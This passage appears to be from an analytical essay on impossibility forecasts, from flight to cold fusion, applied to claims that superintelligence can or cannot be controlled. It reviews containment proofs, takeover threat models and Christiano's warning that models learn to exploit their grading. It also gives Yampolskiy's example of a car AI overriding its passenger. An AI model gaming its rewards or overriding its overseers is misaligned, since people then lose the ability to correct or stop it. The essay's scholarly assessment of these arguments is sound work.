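Large samples of forecasts would often count the same prediction many times, because many writers dismissed the same machines. Suppose that 120 of 200 claims dismiss perpetual motion, all correctly, and that half of the other 80 are wrong. The error rate is then 40 ÷ 200, or 20%, for the whole sample, but 50% without perpetual motion. Those 120 correct dismissals are very little help in judging a dismissal of a new kind of machine, so researchers should report the error rate for each type of machine as well as the total.

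## What separated the right calls from the wrong ones

Nobody has drawn a fair sample of impossibility claims, so the best way to learn what the correct ones had in common is to compare the arguments in cases we know well. Another case like LeConte's and Bickerton's is that of the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell, who calculated in 1941 that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off to carry one pound to the Moon and back. Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017) reprints the chapter of *Profiles of the Future* (1962) in which Clarke rebutted Campbell's paper. Clarke put the correct figure at very roughly one ton. He wrote that Campbell's mathematics was impeccable, but that Campbell had chosen a wasteful path and an acceleration so low that the rocket would burn most of its fuel working against gravity near the ground.

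The table compares fourteen claims. Where the claimant left the bridging premise unstated, it gives the one the argument needed.

| Claim | Kind | Quantitative argument? | Bridging premise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Academy, 1775: perpetual motion and squaring the circle are not worth examining | Impossible in principle (suspected) | No | New attempts will fail as the old ones did | Right so far, and proved for the circle |
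| LeConte, 1888: no machine can fly with a person aboard | Impossible in principle | Yes | No engine can beat muscle for its weight | Wrong |
| Newcomb, 1901–03: no known means can make a practical flying machine | Impossible in practice | In part | A big machine copies the shape and speed of a small one | Wrong |
| Vernadsky, 1922: people will control atomic energy, perhaps after a century | Inevitable | No | A usable reaction exists | Right |
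| Bickerton, 1926: nobody can shoot anything to the Moon | Impossible in principle | Yes | The explosive has to escape too | Wrong |
| Rutherford, 1933: no atomic power with present means | Impossible in practice | Yes | The experimenter pays for every reaction | Right as qualified |
| Campbell, 1941: a return trip to the Moon takes a million tons per pound | Impossible in practice | Yes | The rocket climbs slowly on a wasteful path | Wrong |
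| Bhabha, 1955: controlled fusion energy within two decades | Inevitable, with a date | No | Fusion will develop about as fast as fission | Wrong |
| Simon, 1960: machines able to do any human work within twenty years | Inevitable, with a date | No | Early successes will carry over to all work | Wrong |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960: no computer alone will match a qualified translator | Impossible altogether | No | People must write down what the machine knows | Wrong |
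| Kennedy, 1963: perhaps 15 to 25 nuclear states in the 1970s | Conditional warning | Yes, a count of capable states | States that can build the bomb will do so | Did not happen, but policy changed |
| Parnas, 1985: nobody could justify trust in missile defence software | Impossible in practice | No | The defence must work without a realistic test | Open |
| Critics of cold fusion, 1989: deuterium in palladium cannot fuse fast enough to give useful heat | Impossible in principle | Yes | The metal does not squeeze the nuclei together | Right so far |
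| Haroche and Raimond, 1996: no large quantum computations in the foreseeable future | Impossible in practice | Yes | Error correction cannot keep up with noise | Open, though small codes contradict the premise |

### Numbers did not mark the right calls

Among the eleven claims with a clear outcome, the use of numbers did not separate the right calls from the wrong ones. Six claims came with numbers, and two of those were right. Two of the five without numbers were also right. If we leave out Newcomb, whose case was only partly quantitative, both groups were right 40% of the time. LeConte, Bickerton and Campbell all made calculations and were wrong, while the Academy was right about perpetual motion without calculating what such a machine would need.

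A prediction made without numbers can also be right by luck. JF Ptak Science Books (2021) quotes an 1848 *Scientific American* article predicting that "the navigation of the air" would certainly rank among the great improvements of the age. The reason given was that the age was full of great discoveries, but the same reason would have supported a prediction of perpetual motion equally well.

Luck doesn't fully explain why the Academy was right. *No-way physics* (Crease, 2007) describes what the mathematician Edmund Whittaker called postulates of impotence. Such a postulate asserts, without mentioning any measurement or equation, that "all attempts to do a certain thing, however made, are bound to fail". The first two laws of thermodynamics are examples, and physicists trust them because so many of their other consequences turn out to be true. *A Physicist's Guide to Skepticism* (Rothman,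 1988) makes a related distinction between laws of denial, such as the conservation of energy, and laws of permission, such as Newton's laws of motion. A law of permission gives precise predictions only in simple cases, so anyone who uses one to rule out a machine has to describe the machine correctly first, which Campbell didn't do.

Numbers make a mistake easier to find. Readers could check LeConte's assumption about engines against an engine that already existed, but Kelvin's lack of faith in aeroplanes gave them nothing to test.

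### Markers that did better

In the correct impossibility claims, the reason mostly covered everything the claim did. Rutherford's claim was about existing methods, and his energy balance applied to them. Critics of cold fusion examined the ways palladium might help nuclei fuse and found none nearly strong enough. The five mistaken claims ruled out every design for a reason that applied to only one. LeConte had ruled out only engines no better than muscle, Newcomb only scaled-up copies, and Bar-Hillel only knowledge that people write down by hand.

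A careful reader could have applied the test even before the exceptions were built, because all five, or strong hints of them, were already in print. Three years before LeConte wrote, Mather had warned against treating animals as the limit. Newcomb conceded Bell's point about combining small machines. Goddard's work on rockets was available to both Bickerton and Campbell, and Bar-Hillel discussed learning machines in the same paper in which he declared the goal unattainable.

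A known exception does not by itself refute a claim that something is impossible. Muons can make nuclei fuse at low temperatures, but the critics of cold fusion were still right, because nothing in the Utah cells could do what a muon does. The Academy's case is less clear, because a principle already known in 1775 ruled out perpetual motion wheels driven by weights, but nothing comparable ruled out squaring the circle.

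Skilled people can test whether an argument that a technology is impossible covers every design by trying to find one that it doesn't. Crease gives the example of James Clerk Maxwell, who imagined a tiny creature opening a door between two halves of a box to let only the fast molecules through to one side. Heat would then flow from the colder side to the hotter one, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. The debate over this creature clarified the law, and nobody has built a machine that breaks it.

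Locating a limit, instead of merely showing that one exists, turned out to be a poor marker. Newcomb never said how large a flying machine could be, which looks like the obvious flaw in his case. But LeConte did name a limit, 50 pounds, and Bickerton found a shortfall of a factor of ten, and both were wrong anyway. Even an enormous shortfall can be misleading. Campbell's answer was about a million times too large. In the rocket equation the required speed is in an exponent, so, taking a ton as 2,000 pounds and ignoring the weight of the empty rocket, the error in speed that would produce his answer is only

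ln(2 × 10⁹) ÷ ln(2,000) ≈ 21.4 ÷ 7.6 ≈ 2.8

The gap in cold fusion was far larger, but it was safe to rely on only because physicists had also examined the metal.

An example in nature is much better evidence, but only that something is possible. Birds fly and people translate, so no law of nature forbids either. Anyone who calls such a thing impossible in principle has to explain why a machine could not do what an animal or a person does. The example doesn't show when a machine will do it. The Sun runs on fusion, but Bhabha's forecast of fusion power within two decades was still far too early. The lack of a natural example is weak evidence that something is impossible, since nothing in nature had left the Earth by rocket before people did.

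Conditions made several claims true, but they did so by making the claims smaller. Clarke quotes the astronomer William Pickering, who calculated a few years after the Wrights' first flights how much power a faster aeroplane would need. Air resistance grows as the square of the speed and the power as its cube. If 30 horsepower gave 40 miles an hour, then 100 miles an hour would take

30 × (100 ÷ 40)³ ≈ 470 horsepower

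Pickering concluded that aeroplanes had no hope of racing trains or cars "with our present devices". By his formula, 400 miles an hour would take 30,000 horsepower. A British seaplane passed that speed in 1931 with less than a tenth of the power, because designers had made aeroplanes much sleeker. His condition kept the claim true but didn't make it a useful guide to the next twenty years. Newcomb chose the wrong condition when he opened his 1901 essay by saying that the prospects for flight depended on new scientific discoveries, because flight mostly needed better engineering.

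Forecasters who said what would change their minds could still be wrong. Newcomb named discoveries that would have changed his mind about flight, but the Wrights flew without any of them. Landau did name the right condition for nuclear power. Stating such conditions does help other people notice sooner when a forecaster is wrong.

The inevitability claims are too few to support much of a comparison. Vernadsky, Bhabha and Simon all lacked a measured rate of progress, and Vernadsky, the only one of the three who was right, had allowed for a delay of a century.

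The scope of the reason is therefore the best marker, examples in nature work in one direction, and conditions help if people read them. None of this amounts to a proven rule. Of the eight impossibility claims with a clear outcome, three were right. A meaningless marker that picked three of the eight at random would find exactly those three one time in 56. But anyone who tries six markers has a better chance of a lucky match, roughly

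1 − (55/56)⁶ ≈ 10%

Hindsight also makes it suspiciously easy to judge whether LeConte's reason covered every aeroplane.

### Clarke, Deutsch and the wonders that never came

Clarke divided mistaken dismissals into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, the critic has all the relevant facts but cannot accept the conclusion they support. In a failure of imagination, the critic reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for a vital fact that nobody has discovered yet. The distinction is useful because only a failure of nerve can be corrected at the time.

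Clarke's best example of a failure of nerve involves Vannevar Bush, who had directed American science during the Second World War. In December 1945 Bush told a Senate committee that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket carrying an atomic bomb was "impossible for many years". Clarke replied that anyone who knew the bomb weighed five tons could work out that the rocket would weigh about 200 tons, compared with 14 for the German V-2. The American and Soviet governments faced the same figure but disagreed about whether such a large rocket was worth building. American planners largely set long-range rockets aside for almost half a decade, while Soviet engineers built the rocket and flew it in 1957.

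Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reprints an example Clarke gave of a failure of imagination. In 1835, the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people could never know the chemical composition of the heavenly bodies, but within decades astronomers were determining it from the spectrum of starlight. Clarke thought nobody could have foreseen this. That is a little generous to Comte, because Joseph von Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of dark lines in the Sun's spectrum by 1814, although nobody yet knew what they meant.

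The less-quoted half of Clarke's law is that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is possible, "he is almost certainly right". The half about impossibility fits flight and rockets very well, since the doubters LeConte, Newcomb and Bickerton were 65, 68 and 84. The half about possibility fails for cold fusion, which Martin Fleischmann claimed to have achieved when he was 61 and a Fellow of the Royal Society. Orzel, in *Thoughts on Clarke’s Laws*, calls this half ridiculous and points to a long tradition of eminent physicists proclaiming that ludicrous things are possible.

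In February 1977, Isaac Asimov offered a correction to Clarke's first law, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws*. He argued that if the public rallies with great fervour to an idea that elderly scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right after all. His reason, quoted in *Asimov’s Corollary* (2025), was that people believe what comforts them. That is a good reason to discount public enthusiasm, but it is not evidence that a technology is impossible, since many people also longed to fly before aircraft existed.

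Deutsch makes the more ambitious claim that people can achieve any task that the laws of nature allow, given the right knowledge. He argues that if people were bound to fail at a task whatever they learned, the fact that they must always fail would itself be a law of nature forbidding the task. Every task is therefore either forbidden or achievable. In an interview, Deutsch admitted that this is counterintuitive and that he finds himself "grasping for a third possibility".

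Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* considers the objection that Deutsch's claim that problems can be solved with the right knowledge is a tautology, since it seems to say only that people can solve a problem if they know how. It replies that Deutsch also denies there is any barrier to acquiring that knowledge, which makes the claim substantial. In *About Whether Solutions in General Are Possible*, Deutsch (2007) writes that no "anthropocentric spite" in the laws of physics limits human improvement.

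Deutsch's principle is that anything the laws of nature allow can be achieved with the right knowledge. This is little help to a forecaster. Eliason quotes a version from Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* that covers tasks to be performed "in a given time with given resources". By that version, fusion power by 1975 was achievable with the right knowledge, as long as no law ruled it out. But nobody had that knowledge, and the principle does not specify how long it takes to acquire.

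Whether a technology can be built also depends on the materials available. Deutsch distinguishes performing a task from the larger job of also finding the resources and building the machine. He calls the larger job "pharaonic", after the pharaoh who made the Israelites find their own materials for bricks, and accepts that whether it is possible depends partly on local conditions. For example, building the first reactor required a planet with enough uranium-235 left.

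One objection to both men is that most of the technologies people have long wanted never arrived, as Vaclav Smil argues from history in *Invention and Innovation*. Kirkus Reviews lists fusion power, travel in vacuum tubes and cereals that fix their own nitrogen among his examples of ideas that have not matured, and remarks that "90% of a breakthrough does not count for much". Smil and Deutsch can both be right, because Smil describes what people have managed so far and Deutsch describes what they could do if they knew enough.

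"It will never happen" is an excellent bet on this record, but it may contain no information. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes an imaginary futurist who denies every predicted upheaval and has the best record of anyone, though a rock carved with "nothing ever changes" would do as well. If the rule is right 99.9% of the time and ten experts all rely on it, a listener who takes their agreement as fresh evidence will become more than 99.9% sure. The listener has learned nothing and will miss the one case in a thousand that matters.

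### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

Suppose that an argument against some machine has passed every test above. It could still contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of an event is really giving its probability if the argument is sound. Let X be the event and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

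P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. A proof that X is impossible makes P(X|A) zero, which removes the first term and leaves the second untouched.

For example, suppose that a proof seems to show that nobody can build a certain machine. The logic is perfect, but there is a 5% chance that the bridging premise is false. If it is false, the machine might still be too difficult for other reasons, so we give it a 40% chance. Then

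P(X) = 0 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02

If an argument that a machine is impossible has a 5% chance of being flawed, and the machine would have a 40% chance of being possible if it were, then the machine has a 0.40 × 0.05, or 2%, chance of being possible. That could matter a great deal if the machine were dangerous. The chance can never be more than 5% in this example, because a flaw in the argument would not prove that the machine is possible. The same correction applies to arguments that a technology is sure to come. With the same figures, the probability that it comes is 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05, or 97%.

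A 5% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and a calculation. If the theory has a 99% chance of being adequate, the model 97% and the calculation 99%, then

P(A) = 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.99 ≈ 0.95

Wrong predictions about flight and rockets nearly always came from a faulty model. LeConte, Newcomb, Bickerton and Campbell started from sound physics and mostly did their sums correctly, so checking only the arithmetic would have missed the mistake. Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old seems to be another failure of the model. In 1895 the engineer John Perry objected that heat might travel through the deep Earth more easily than Kelvin assumed, and geophysicists now think this assumption was a bigger error than leaving out radioactive heat. Ord and colleagues instead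 give the estimate as a failure of theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet.

The formula gives little support to perpetual motion, even though no argument is certain to be sound. The chance that the conservation of energy fails at all is tiny, and the chance that it fails in a way that would make a machine of wheels and weights work is even smaller, because the formula multiplies the chance of failure by the chance that the failure would help. P(X|not A) is usually the hardest number to estimate, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. Readers who doubt the 40% used above can try 4% and 80%, which give 0.2% and 4%.

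A second argument makes an error much less likely if it can fail only for different reasons from the first. The calculation of how rarely deuterium nuclei fuse and the absence of neutrons were two nearly independent reasons to reject cold fusion. If each had a 5% chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be about 0.25%. LeConte and Newcomb, who seemed to be independent authorities against the aeroplane, both relied on the square-cube law and were wrong because of the same oversight about speed.

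## Claims that superintelligence cannot be controlled, or surely can

Several researchers say they have proved that people could never fully control a superintelligence. Others think control is likely, or even easy. Control here means that people can keep an AI's behaviour within limits they set, and can correct or stop it. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so we can't yet judge these claims by results. But we can check whether the argument for each claim supports its whole conclusion, a test that would have caught LeConte's mistake about flying machines.

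### The argument from the halting problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use the halting problem to argue that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. They call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a checker that can recognise harmful programs. Their proof that no perfect checker exists runs:

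1. Suppose there is a checker that takes any program and any input, and always answers correctly whether running them will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people exactly when T stops.
4. The checker's answer about the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that nothing can do this for every T and I, so the checker cannot exist.

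The proof is correct. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can run any program a general-purpose computer can run, on inputs as complicated as the world. That assumption is reasonable but easily met. They also quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber "is in effect a universal machine". By the same argument, no algorithm can predict in every case whether a clerk with enough paper will do harm, although employers can supervise clerks in practice.

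Fred Cohen published a similar proof about computer viruses in 1987. Suppose a virus detector is always right. Someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the detector calls it harmless, so either answer would be wrong. Companies began selling antivirus software at about the same time, and it has caught enormous numbers of viruses since. It also misses some, and Cohen's proof implies that any detector must either miss some viruses or raise some false alarms.

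Practical program checkers get around these theorems by sorting programs into "safe", "unsafe" and "cannot tell". A cautious user refuses to run anything in the last group. A sound checker never passes a harmful program, but it rejects some harmless ones. Turing's theorem guarantees that the "cannot tell" group is never empty, but it does not determine how many useful programs end up there. For some purposes, such as finding code that could hang an operating system, checkers have settled a great many cases.

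The argument therefore depends on the premise that people must reach a verdict on whatever program they are given, but AI developers can choose what to build. Yampolskiy believes that control is impossible, yet his earlier paper *On Controllability of AI* (2020) notes that the containment proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

Alfonseca and colleagues reply that restricting the class of programs will not help, because superintelligent machines will use general-purpose programming languages and take the state of the world as their input. The first reason is weak, since a program that prints "hello" is easy to check in any language. The second is much stronger, because nobody knows how to prove what an AI will cause once it reads the news and acts on it. But the main obstacle there is that nobody can write an adequate specification, as Parnas argued about missile defence, and that would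 remain true even if Turing's theorem were false.

They also concede that approximate methods might leave only an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. Most people would be satisfied with an arbitrarily small error rate, so this concession greatly weakens the title's claim.

An earlier version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), compares judging a superintelligence to the busy beaver puzzle, which asks which simple machine with a given number of internal states writes the most symbols before stopping. Alfonseca and colleagues thought that judging a superintelligence would be harder still. In 2016 mathematicians knew the answer to the puzzle only for machines with up to four states, and about 40 five-state machines remained unsolved. In July 2024 an online collaboration settled every five-state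 machine with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed that the record-holder from 1989, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, is the winner.

The general puzzle is still undecidable, but people were able to solve it for five states. But confirming the winner took 35 years, even though each machine's complete rules fit on one line, which is not encouraging for anyone who wants to check a large AI. People trust everyday software without proof that it is safe, and at the end of the 2016 version, Alfonseca and colleagues say it is "not obvious" whether people could trust a superintelligence in the same way. This cautious conclusion is more defensible than the one in the title.

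### Machines built to stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that the theorem holds for arbitrary AI systems and argue that developers should therefore build systems that are certain to stop. A standard neural network does a fixed number of calculations for each input, so it always stops. If its inputs are *L* bits long, someone could in principle run all 2^*L* of them and check every output.

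This would take far too long. A message of 1,000 words, at 16 bits a word, has 16,000 bits, so there are

2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁸¹⁶

possible messages. Checking them all is possible in principle and impossible in practice. Melo and colleagues suggest a quicker method, which divides the inputs into regions where the network behaves simply, but a large network has a huge number of regions too.

Their preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), adds that the guarantee disappears when developers turn a model into an agent by running it in a loop, because the loop may never end even though each step does. Limiting the number of steps restores the guarantee. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a machine that always stops is not necessarily aligned with what people want. It can do a lot of harm before it stops. They also assume that someone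 has already written a function that judges which outputs are acceptable, and writing that function is probably the hardest part. Their reply refutes one argument that control is impossible, but it does not show how to achieve control.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) addresses the objection that Turing's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers because their memory is finite. It uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's theorem about finite structures to show that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly expressive AI "infallibly, completely, and tractably" across all finite hardware configurations. But a developer only has to certify one configuration. A checker that rejects any system it cannot judge also gives up only completeness, and can still be infallible about the systems it passes.

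Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, also argue from undecidability that full control is impossible. They think "some degree of soft controllability" would remain, and propose that AI agents with different goals could keep one another in check. To test this, they ran ten ethical debates between chatbots and analysed 1,029 comments. Open models changed their opinions under pressure more often than commercial ones. Because the experiment only tested how chatbots argue, it is very weak evidence that rival superintelligences would protect people from each other.

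The number of proofs that superintelligence cannot be controlled adds little support to the claim, because they share a weak premise, that control requires a method that is right in every case. LeConte's and Newcomb's cases against the aeroplane also shared a weak point.

### Four ways to stop a car

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defines the control problem as how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger says "Please stop the car!"

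- Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it does not wait for an order. It takes the passenger to the gym because exercise would do them good.

He argues that explicit control is unsafe, that delegated control is not control at all, and that the other two kinds trade off safety against control. He writes, "Humanity is either protected or respected, but not both."

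His proof against explicit control uses the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has not followed the order. This shows that no machine can follow every order a person can put into words. It does not show that control in general is impossible, because the paradox concerns only one odd type of order. A lift could not obey a button marked "Ignore this button" either, but its passengers would still control it. Similarly, an AI that replied that the order made no sense, and then waited for another, would still be within its limits, and people could still stop it.

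Yampolskiy has a better argument against delegated control. If an AI's values are superior to ours, they differ from ours, so it must either overrule us or change us until we agree. That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to hand decisions over to a wise machine, but it matters less to people who only want to keep the ability to correct the AI. Yampolskiy concedes that developers could trade some capability for some control, and that the result could be "very beneficial" with "only a limited degree of risk".

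He supports his case with impossibility results from many other fields, and says that solving the control problem would mean that several of them are wrong. One result, from control theory, is that a regulator that responds only to errors can never be perfect, because if it removed every error it would have nothing left to respond to. A thermostat is such a regulator, yet it keeps a room comfortable. The result would conflict with a solution to the control problem only if the solution had to be perfect.

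Yampolskiy also complains that nobody has proved the control problem solvable, although computer scientists normally check this before investing in a solution. The complaint is fair, but the lack of a proof is weak evidence either way. He quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks that clean algorithmic problems usually turn out to be either solvable within ten years or provably impossible, and that early failures are little evidence of which. Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes on how much an impossibility claim covers, notes that the possible minds include human ones, "some of whom are nice". Kind people show that a mind can care about others, but they are not an example of control over something far more intelligent, and there seems to be no such example in nature.

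### Zero failures for a hundred years

In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), Yampolskiy compared controlling a superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as perpetual motion. He said developers would have to write the most complex software ever with "zero bugs" on the first try and keep it bug-free for a hundred years or more. In September 2026 he told another podcast, The Great Simplification, that he is publishing more proofs to convince people that this is "an impossibility result".

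The analogy between controllable AI and a perpetual motion machine is weak because conservation of energy rules out every design for such a machine, while no known law rules out every design for controllable AI. Most bugs are also harmless. Fridman objected that there is a big leap from a system that does something unintended to one that kills billions of people. Yampolskiy answered that damage grows with capability, so if a system that can affect all of humanity fails, it could harm all of humanity.

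The relevant number is then the yearly chance of a failure that nobody can repair. A constant yearly chance adds up in the same way as in Snow's forecast of a nuclear explosion:

| Yearly chance | Chance within 100 years | Chance within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% |

People who would accept a total risk of 1% over a century can therefore allow about 0.01% a year, which is an extremely demanding limit but not zero.

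"Perpetual" does matter to the argument, since any fixed yearly risk adds up to near certainty if it goes on for long enough. But the risk need not stay fixed. If it were 0.5% in the first year and halved every year after that, the total for all time would be at most

0.5% + 0.25% + 0.125% + … = 1%

Yampolskiy expects the risk to grow because AI systems will keep improving, modifying themselves and interacting with malicious people. He may be right, but he has no measurements of the trend.

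Yampolskiy's main objection to tolerating some risk is that an existential failure cannot be repaired. The victim of an ordinary security breach can get a new password or credit card, but nobody recovers from extinction. He writes that there is "no such thing as partial safety" where existential impacts are concerned. This is a good reason to insist on a very low risk, but a risk of 0.01% is still not as bad as one of 50%, and the argument does not show that 0.01% is unachievable. A person can think that no such risk is worth taking without believing that control is impossible.

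His case is more persuasive as an argument about evidence. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the yearly failure rate is below 0.01%, we would need about

3 ÷ 0.0001 = 30,000

years of independent operation without a failure. Running a thousand copies for thirty years would not be enough, because they could all share the same flaw. So even if people did control a superintelligence well enough, they might have no way of knowing it beforehand, which is what Parnas argued about missile defence software.

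Fridman introduced Yampolskiy as someone who puts the probability that AI will kill everyone at 99.99% and "many more nines". The notes to his 2026 interview, The Great Simplification's *Don’t Build Gods*, describe a figure of 99% as an impossibility claim rather than a calibrated forecast. That label is useful because it means nobody should average his figure with other people's forecasts. The figure is too high even for someone who finds his argument convincing, because the formula from Ord and colleagues for a possibly flawed argument, with the same example figures as before, gives a 2% chance that control would work.

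### Arguments from definition and from evolution

Some writers think the word "superintelligence" itself implies that such a system cannot be controlled. Yampolskiy quotes one who describes superhuman intelligences as "by definition capable of escaping any artificial constraints". That definition makes the claim true but leaves open whether anyone can build such a thing. A system that is better than people at every cognitive task would not necessarily win from every starting position. Chess programs have beaten grandmasters after starting without a knight, but even the best program would lose to a grandmaster if it started with only its king and pawns. Nobody knows how large a handicap would offset a superintelligence's advantage.

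Forrest Landry has a more interesting argument, which does not rely on the halting problem or on an AI that wants to escape:

1. A population of machines that maintains and replaces its own parts will change over time, partly by accident.
2. Changes that help the machines last and spread will become more common, whether or not anyone intended them.
3. Machines thrive in conditions that people do not. Making computer chips, for example, involves temperatures and chemicals that would kill us.
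4. To stop this drift, a control system would have to detect, predict and correct all the harmful effects the machines have on the world, and there are too many for any system to model.
5. So over hundreds of years the machines will make the Earth unlivable for people.

Step 2 requires changes that pass from one generation to the next. Unlike living things, digital machines can largely prevent such changes in their software. If every copy of a program must match a 256-bit fingerprint of the original, a random alteration goes undetected with a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶, or 10⁻⁷⁷. This check does not protect factories, worn parts or systems that keep learning, so it limits the scope of Landry's argument but does not refute it.

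Step 4 is the bridging premise, and it resembles the early objection that noise would ruin any quantum computer. That objection was sound for machines that could not correct errors faster than they arose. A control system does not have to predict every effect. It might be enough to detect when the air or temperature starts to leave the range people need, and act in time. Whether people can contain the drift depends on how quickly harmful changes appear and how quickly people can reverse them, and Landry estimates neither rate.

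### Hard, but not impossible

Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would "feel very relaxed" about the chances of eventual success if researchers had 200 years and no penalty for failure, although Yudkowsky is often grouped with those who say control is impossible. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky wrote that a textbook from a hundred years in the future would probably let people build a safe superintelligence within six months. He worries that researchers do not have that textbook and will have to succeed at the first critical attempt.

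Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, limits its prediction to superintelligence built with anything like today's methods and understanding. The title omits this condition, much as newspapers omitted Rutherford's when they reported that atomic power was moonshine. The conditional claim is that control is impossible in practice, and it might no longer apply if methods improved.

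On the podcast The Great Simplification in December 2025, Soares compared building superintelligence to flying in an aeroplane with no landing gear. The engineers plan to build the gear during the flight and think they have an 80% chance of succeeding. A 20% chance of a fatal crash is reason enough not to board, so the argument does not depend on control being impossible or even unlikely.

The comparison assumes that nobody gets to practise landing. AI companies have released weaker systems for years and repaired many of their faults, so they have had a kind of practice. Soares can answer that a method that works on a system too weak to resist may fail on one strong enough to resist. Both points are reasonable, and the dispute is about how much of what people learn from weak systems applies to strong ones.

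Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as a longstanding believer that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. But in September 2026 he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In November, according to Forbes Australia, he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading.

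A warning is more informative from someone who used to be more hopeful than from someone who has always given it. But Christiano's "high" could mean many things. If he means 30% over three years, the yearly risk is about 11%, over a thousand times the 0.01% in the table. If nothing has happened by November 2029, that won't refute a forecast of 30%, just as the success of the chain reaction didn't refute Fermi's forecast of 10%. Christiano's forecast would be much more useful with a number. Semafor reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, did give one, telling the BBC that a 10% risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate".

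### Confidence that control will work

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, is perhaps the best-known optimist. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Fridman's podcast, including LeCun and Yampolskiy. In its reconstruction, LeCun argues that AI will improve gradually and that people will have personal AI assistants at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them. He adds that every technological breakthrough so far has led to countermeasures, and that new discoveries spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. He concludes that the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable.

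Past countermeasures are good evidence about harms that people can recover from, but poor evidence about harms that nobody survives, because no historical record could contain such a harm. Effective countermeasures have also not always followed a dangerous technology. More than eighty years after the first nuclear reactor, no country has an effective defence against a large nuclear attack.

Koçak and colleagues find that LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about the present state of AI and that both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. The same pattern appears across 7,526 pairs of conflicting arguments about existential risk, where 40% of the underlying disagreements are about causes, 26% about forecasts, and only 11% about values. The arguments came from guests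 on one podcast, who are not a fair sample of experts, and language models classified the disagreements. Still, if the result is roughly right, much of this dispute is about things people could eventually measure.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in a 2023 essay that AI is easy to control, and put the chance of a catastrophic takeover at about 1%. Their main reason is that developers can read and change every number inside a neural network and rerun it as often as they like, which nobody can do with a person or an animal. This is a real advantage, but their argument also depends on developers knowing which changes will produce good behaviour in situations they have not tested, and developers can read every number without understanding what the numbers do. Their 1% is also the total risk used above for a century, and someone could accept that estimate and still think that building a superintelligence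 is reckless.

The researcher Tobias Baumann, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, put the chance of aligning advanced AI with its operators' goals at about 90%, or 80% after allowing for the views of more pessimistic people. He pointed out that developers can design an AI however they like and need only one approach that works. He is right, but they also have to recognise that approach before they rely on it completely.

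Some people assume that superintelligence can be controlled. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of thought which holds that the first country or company with a superintelligence will dominate all the others. That prediction makes sense only if the operators can control what they have built. In 2023 OpenAI set itself the goal of solving the core technical problems within four years, and said that it was optimistic but could not guarantee success. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024. The four-year target, like Bhabha's forecast for fusion, was not based on a measured rate of progress.

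Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, makes a quantitative case that intelligence alone would not give an AI overwhelming power. He models research as a series of choices about which idea to test next. A researcher picks the best idea a fraction β of the time, and otherwise picks at random from a pool in which a fraction *r* of the ideas are productive, so

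chance of picking a productive idea = β + (1 − β) × *r*

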